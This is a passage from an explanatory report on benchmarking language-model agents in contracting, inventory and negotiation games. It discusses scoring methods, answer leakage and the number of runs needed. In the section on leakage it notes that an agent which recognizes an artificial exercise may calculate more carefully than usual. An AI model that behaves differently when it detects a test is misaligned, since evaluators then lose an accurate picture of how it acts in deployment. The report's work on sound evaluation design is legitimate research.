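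Paying $15,000 for an unadapted unit worth $10,000 would have been foolish, so those games don't show whether the buyers neglected a useful right. Yao and colleagues therefore told new buyers that the seller had already adapted the unit. None of these buyers used the option or offered more than $1,000. That was the profitable choice, because a seller that has already spent $8,000 is better off with $1,000 than with nothing. In separate tests, every seller accepted such an offer. A benchmark that counted how often buyers exercised their rights would have scored the same models 100% in one version and 0% in the other, although they decided correctly in both.

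After each game, both agents answered one question about the rules, such as what the seller's profit would have been if it had adapted the unit and the buyer hadn't used its option. Every answer was correct in both versions. This makes a misunderstanding of the payoffs less likely, but a single question covers only one rule, and a correct answer doesn't show whether the agent used that rule when it decided.

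Yao and colleagues also changed the option price, much as the test above changes B's quote. They made up 32 new sets of numbers and played each at one price where adapting raises the seller's profit and one where it lowers it. Half of the unprofitable prices would expose a seller that checks only whether the option price exceeds its cost, and the other half would expose one that checks only whether the price exceeds the unadapted unit's value. Every seller adapted when doing so raised profit. When adapting would have lowered profit, 184 of 185 sellers left the unit alone, counting some extra games with option prices too high for any buyer. Buyers used the option exactly when the unit was worth more to them than the price.

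These models base their decisions on a stated price when the rules fit in one prompt, the decision comes a few messages later, and nobody argues with them. If similar models failed at turn 200, arithmetic probably wouldn't be the cause. The game didn't include long delays, other purchases or free conversation, so it doesn't show how the models would perform under those conditions.

### Separating a wrong diagnosis from a costly response

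Some decisions have no simple threshold like 113, because the agent has to infer the facts from unreliable signs. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, July 2026) tested such a case. An agent orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks, during which any of six conditions can worsen: demand, the supplier, freight rates, the port, product quality and the Suez Canal. The agent never sees these conditions directly. It gets a weekly report with signs such as waiting times at the port, and it has to explain every order in writing.

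Deb and Krishnan compare each agent's total cost with those of two programs. One ignores all the warning signs and orders up to a fixed stock level every week. The other, the reference policy, reads the same reports as the agent, calculates the probability of each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the action that costs least on average. The agent's score is

skill = (cost of the simple program − agent's cost) / (cost of the simple program − cost of the reference policy).

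In one episode, the simple program spent $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 on average and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude's skill was therefore 562 / 2,169 = 0.26. A score below 0 means the agent would have done better to ignore every warning.

To measure bad decisions alone, the reference policy should have no information that the agents lack. The benchmark policy in the supermarket simulation was not restricted in this way, so its lead over the agents reflected both their missing information and their bad decisions.

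A separate model read the agents' explanations and recorded which problems they named. The four models each ran 50 episodes.

| Model | Problems noticed | Average skill | Episodes cheaper than the simple program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 |

All four models usually identified a problem in the week it began, and the two with the lowest skill were slightly faster, so the difference in cost must come mainly from how they responded. In one episode, Claude Sonnet 5 recognized that the port was congested but ordered nothing, even though its warehouse was empty, because it counted 104 units delayed in transit as enough stock. DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by ordering 80 more units, although it already had 117 on the way and sold about 20 a week.

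Deb and Krishnan also calculate a "knowing-doing rate," the share of correctly diagnosed problem weeks in which the importer still ran out of stock. It was between 34% and 43% for every model in episodes with long disruptions. As they point out, the rate is a poor measure of failure to act. Across all episodes, the models ran out of stock more often in weeks they diagnosed than in weeks they missed (34% against 19% for Claude Sonnet 5), because severe problems are both easier to notice and more likely to cause a stockout. Sea freight also takes at least three weeks, so a stockout may be the result of an earlier order.

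The paper separates wrong beliefs from poor use of correct ones less cleanly than it suggests. The reference policy uses the exact probabilities that each problem will start and continue, while the agents get only a description in words. An agent could correctly identify a canal closure but order too much because it expects the closure to last much longer than it does. The scoring would count this as a failure to act well on a correct belief, although the agent was wrong about the duration. Asking each agent how long it expected the problem to last would help distinguish the two errors.

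The same principle applies to an old quote from B. If B may have sold out, the correct decision must depend on how likely the quote is to still be valid, not on what the experimenter knows about B's stock.

### Rule-based opponents and the value of failed talks

The year-long shop simulation uses supplier rules adapted from TERMS-Bench, which dates from May 2026. In TERMS-Bench, as in the simulation, a program makes the other side's decisions and a language model only phrases the messages. Every tested model faces an opponent with the same hidden limit, urgency and style, so differences between models don't come from some of them facing a more generous opponent.

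A third of the episodes had no price that suited both sides. The program never breaks its own limit, so any deal in these 600 episodes would have been worse for the agent than no deal. Twelve of the 13 models made no deals, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one. This confirms that recent models rarely accept a price beyond an explicit limit. But the prompt repeated the limit every round and forbade the agent to accept anything worse, so the agents didn't have to remember the limit or work it out.

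The main version of TERMS-Bench also sets the value of walking away to zero. A business version uses other values, but these depend on whether a deal is possible and how urgent it is, so their separate effect can't be isolated. To use the benchmark for the test of B's quote, a developer would have to vary the alternative independently and mention it only once.

Another version links 50 deals and gives the agent a summary of its earlier dealings with each supplier. Zhang and colleagues define a "memory premium" as how much more cash the agent ends up with than in a replay without those summaries, but their paper gives no results for it. A positive premium would show that the summaries helped overall, but not which fact changed which purchase.

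Sajja and Zimmermann provide a harder test of whether agents recognize a deal that is worse than none. In their main setting, from August 2026, a customer and a caterer negotiate 11 weeks of deliveries and payments. If the talks fail, both keep the money they started with. Across all pairings of Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, 159 of 162 negotiations ended in a contract. About 15% of these contracts left at least one side worse off, on average, than no deal.

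The flagship models in the supply-chain study never accepted a loss when they negotiated with copies of themselves. The difference is probably due to catering contracts being much harder to value, since ingredients can spoil, arrive short or rise in price. All nine pairings reached contracts that benefited both sides on average when there was little or no uncertainty, but only three did in one of the two most uncertain settings.

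A customer may have accepted a bad contract because it lacked information, not because it neglected its alternative. Only the caterer knows how often ingredients go missing, but the researchers use those odds to value a contract. Better deals were possible, since a rule-based negotiator under the same restriction could reach contracts that benefited both sides even in the uncertain scenarios. However, its published results are the best from many combinations of settings.

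The team also compared accepted contracts with feasible offers made earlier in the same talks. Their measure of regret ranged from 0% to 27.8% for customers and from 13.7% to 31.5% for suppliers, depending on the model. Accepting a worse offer after passing up a better one is a bargaining error, but the earlier offer is an outside option only if the agent can still accept it.

### How the answer can leak into the test

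A test of memory fails if the agent can find B's price somewhere else, such as in a product listing or the other seller's message. An automatic check like the one in the MERIT memory benchmark would catch exact copies of the price. It could miss a clue such as "we can't match a price that low," so someone should also read a sample of the episodes.

Models may also have learned the right answer in training, because the contracting game comes from a published experiment with human participants and originally used the same numbers. The new option prices guard against this, since an agent that only remembered "the option protects the seller" would have adapted at every price.

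The prompt can reveal the purpose of the test even if it doesn't contain the answer. If B's message is the only quote in 200 turns, or the agent is told to consider alternatives, it gets a hint it wouldn't get at work. An agent that recognizes an artificial exercise may also calculate more carefully than usual. B's quote should therefore arrive among ordinary messages, in the same format as quotes that never matter.

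To test how much the wording mattered, Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to maximize profit, the payoff formulas and the request for a written reason, each in a separate experiment. The sellers' investment decisions stayed the same, but one smaller behavior changed. In the version where the option could lapse, Claude sellers rejected 21 of 65 offers of zero when they gave no reason, and none of 28 when they gave one. Rejecting an offer of zero costs the seller nothing, but the change shows that asking for an explanation can affect what an agent does.

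### How many runs and which opponents

The difference between two refusal rates has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points with 100 episodes for each quote, and up to 31 with 20 episodes. This precision is enough to tell the invented agents apart, but not to show that a new memory system reduced errors by a tenth.

Many published comparisons use few runs. Deb and Krishnan ran each model once per episode, and Sajja and Zimmermann repeated each pairing three times per setting. In the linked deals of TERMS-Bench, Grok 4.20's 75% survival rate comes from only four sessions, one of which went bankrupt. Running many episodes doesn't always help. Yao and colleagues' 96 scenarios are versions of one game with different products, wording and scale, so the researchers treat the results as a check on framing, not as 96 independent experiments, and report no significance tests.

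An agent with the same knowledge can get a different result against a different opponent. When GPT-5 knew the limit of the TERMS-Bench program it was bargaining with, it captured 97% of the surplus. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, agents that knew the other side's limit usually got less than half against language models that opened with extreme demands. Other differences between the two experiments may have contributed to the gap, but an agent that does well against one kind of opponent could still give way to another.

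Messages can affect the agent even when they have no effect on the price. In TERMS-Bench, all 13 models captured about 1 to 6 percentage points less surplus when the opponent's tone reflected its bargaining style than when the tone was muted. The seller in the test of B's quote should therefore use identical wording for every quote. A second round could add pressure, such as a claim that other buyers are waiting. If the agent refuses 118 from a polite seller but accepts it from a pushy one, with B's quote at 100 both times, the quote doesn't yet govern its decision.
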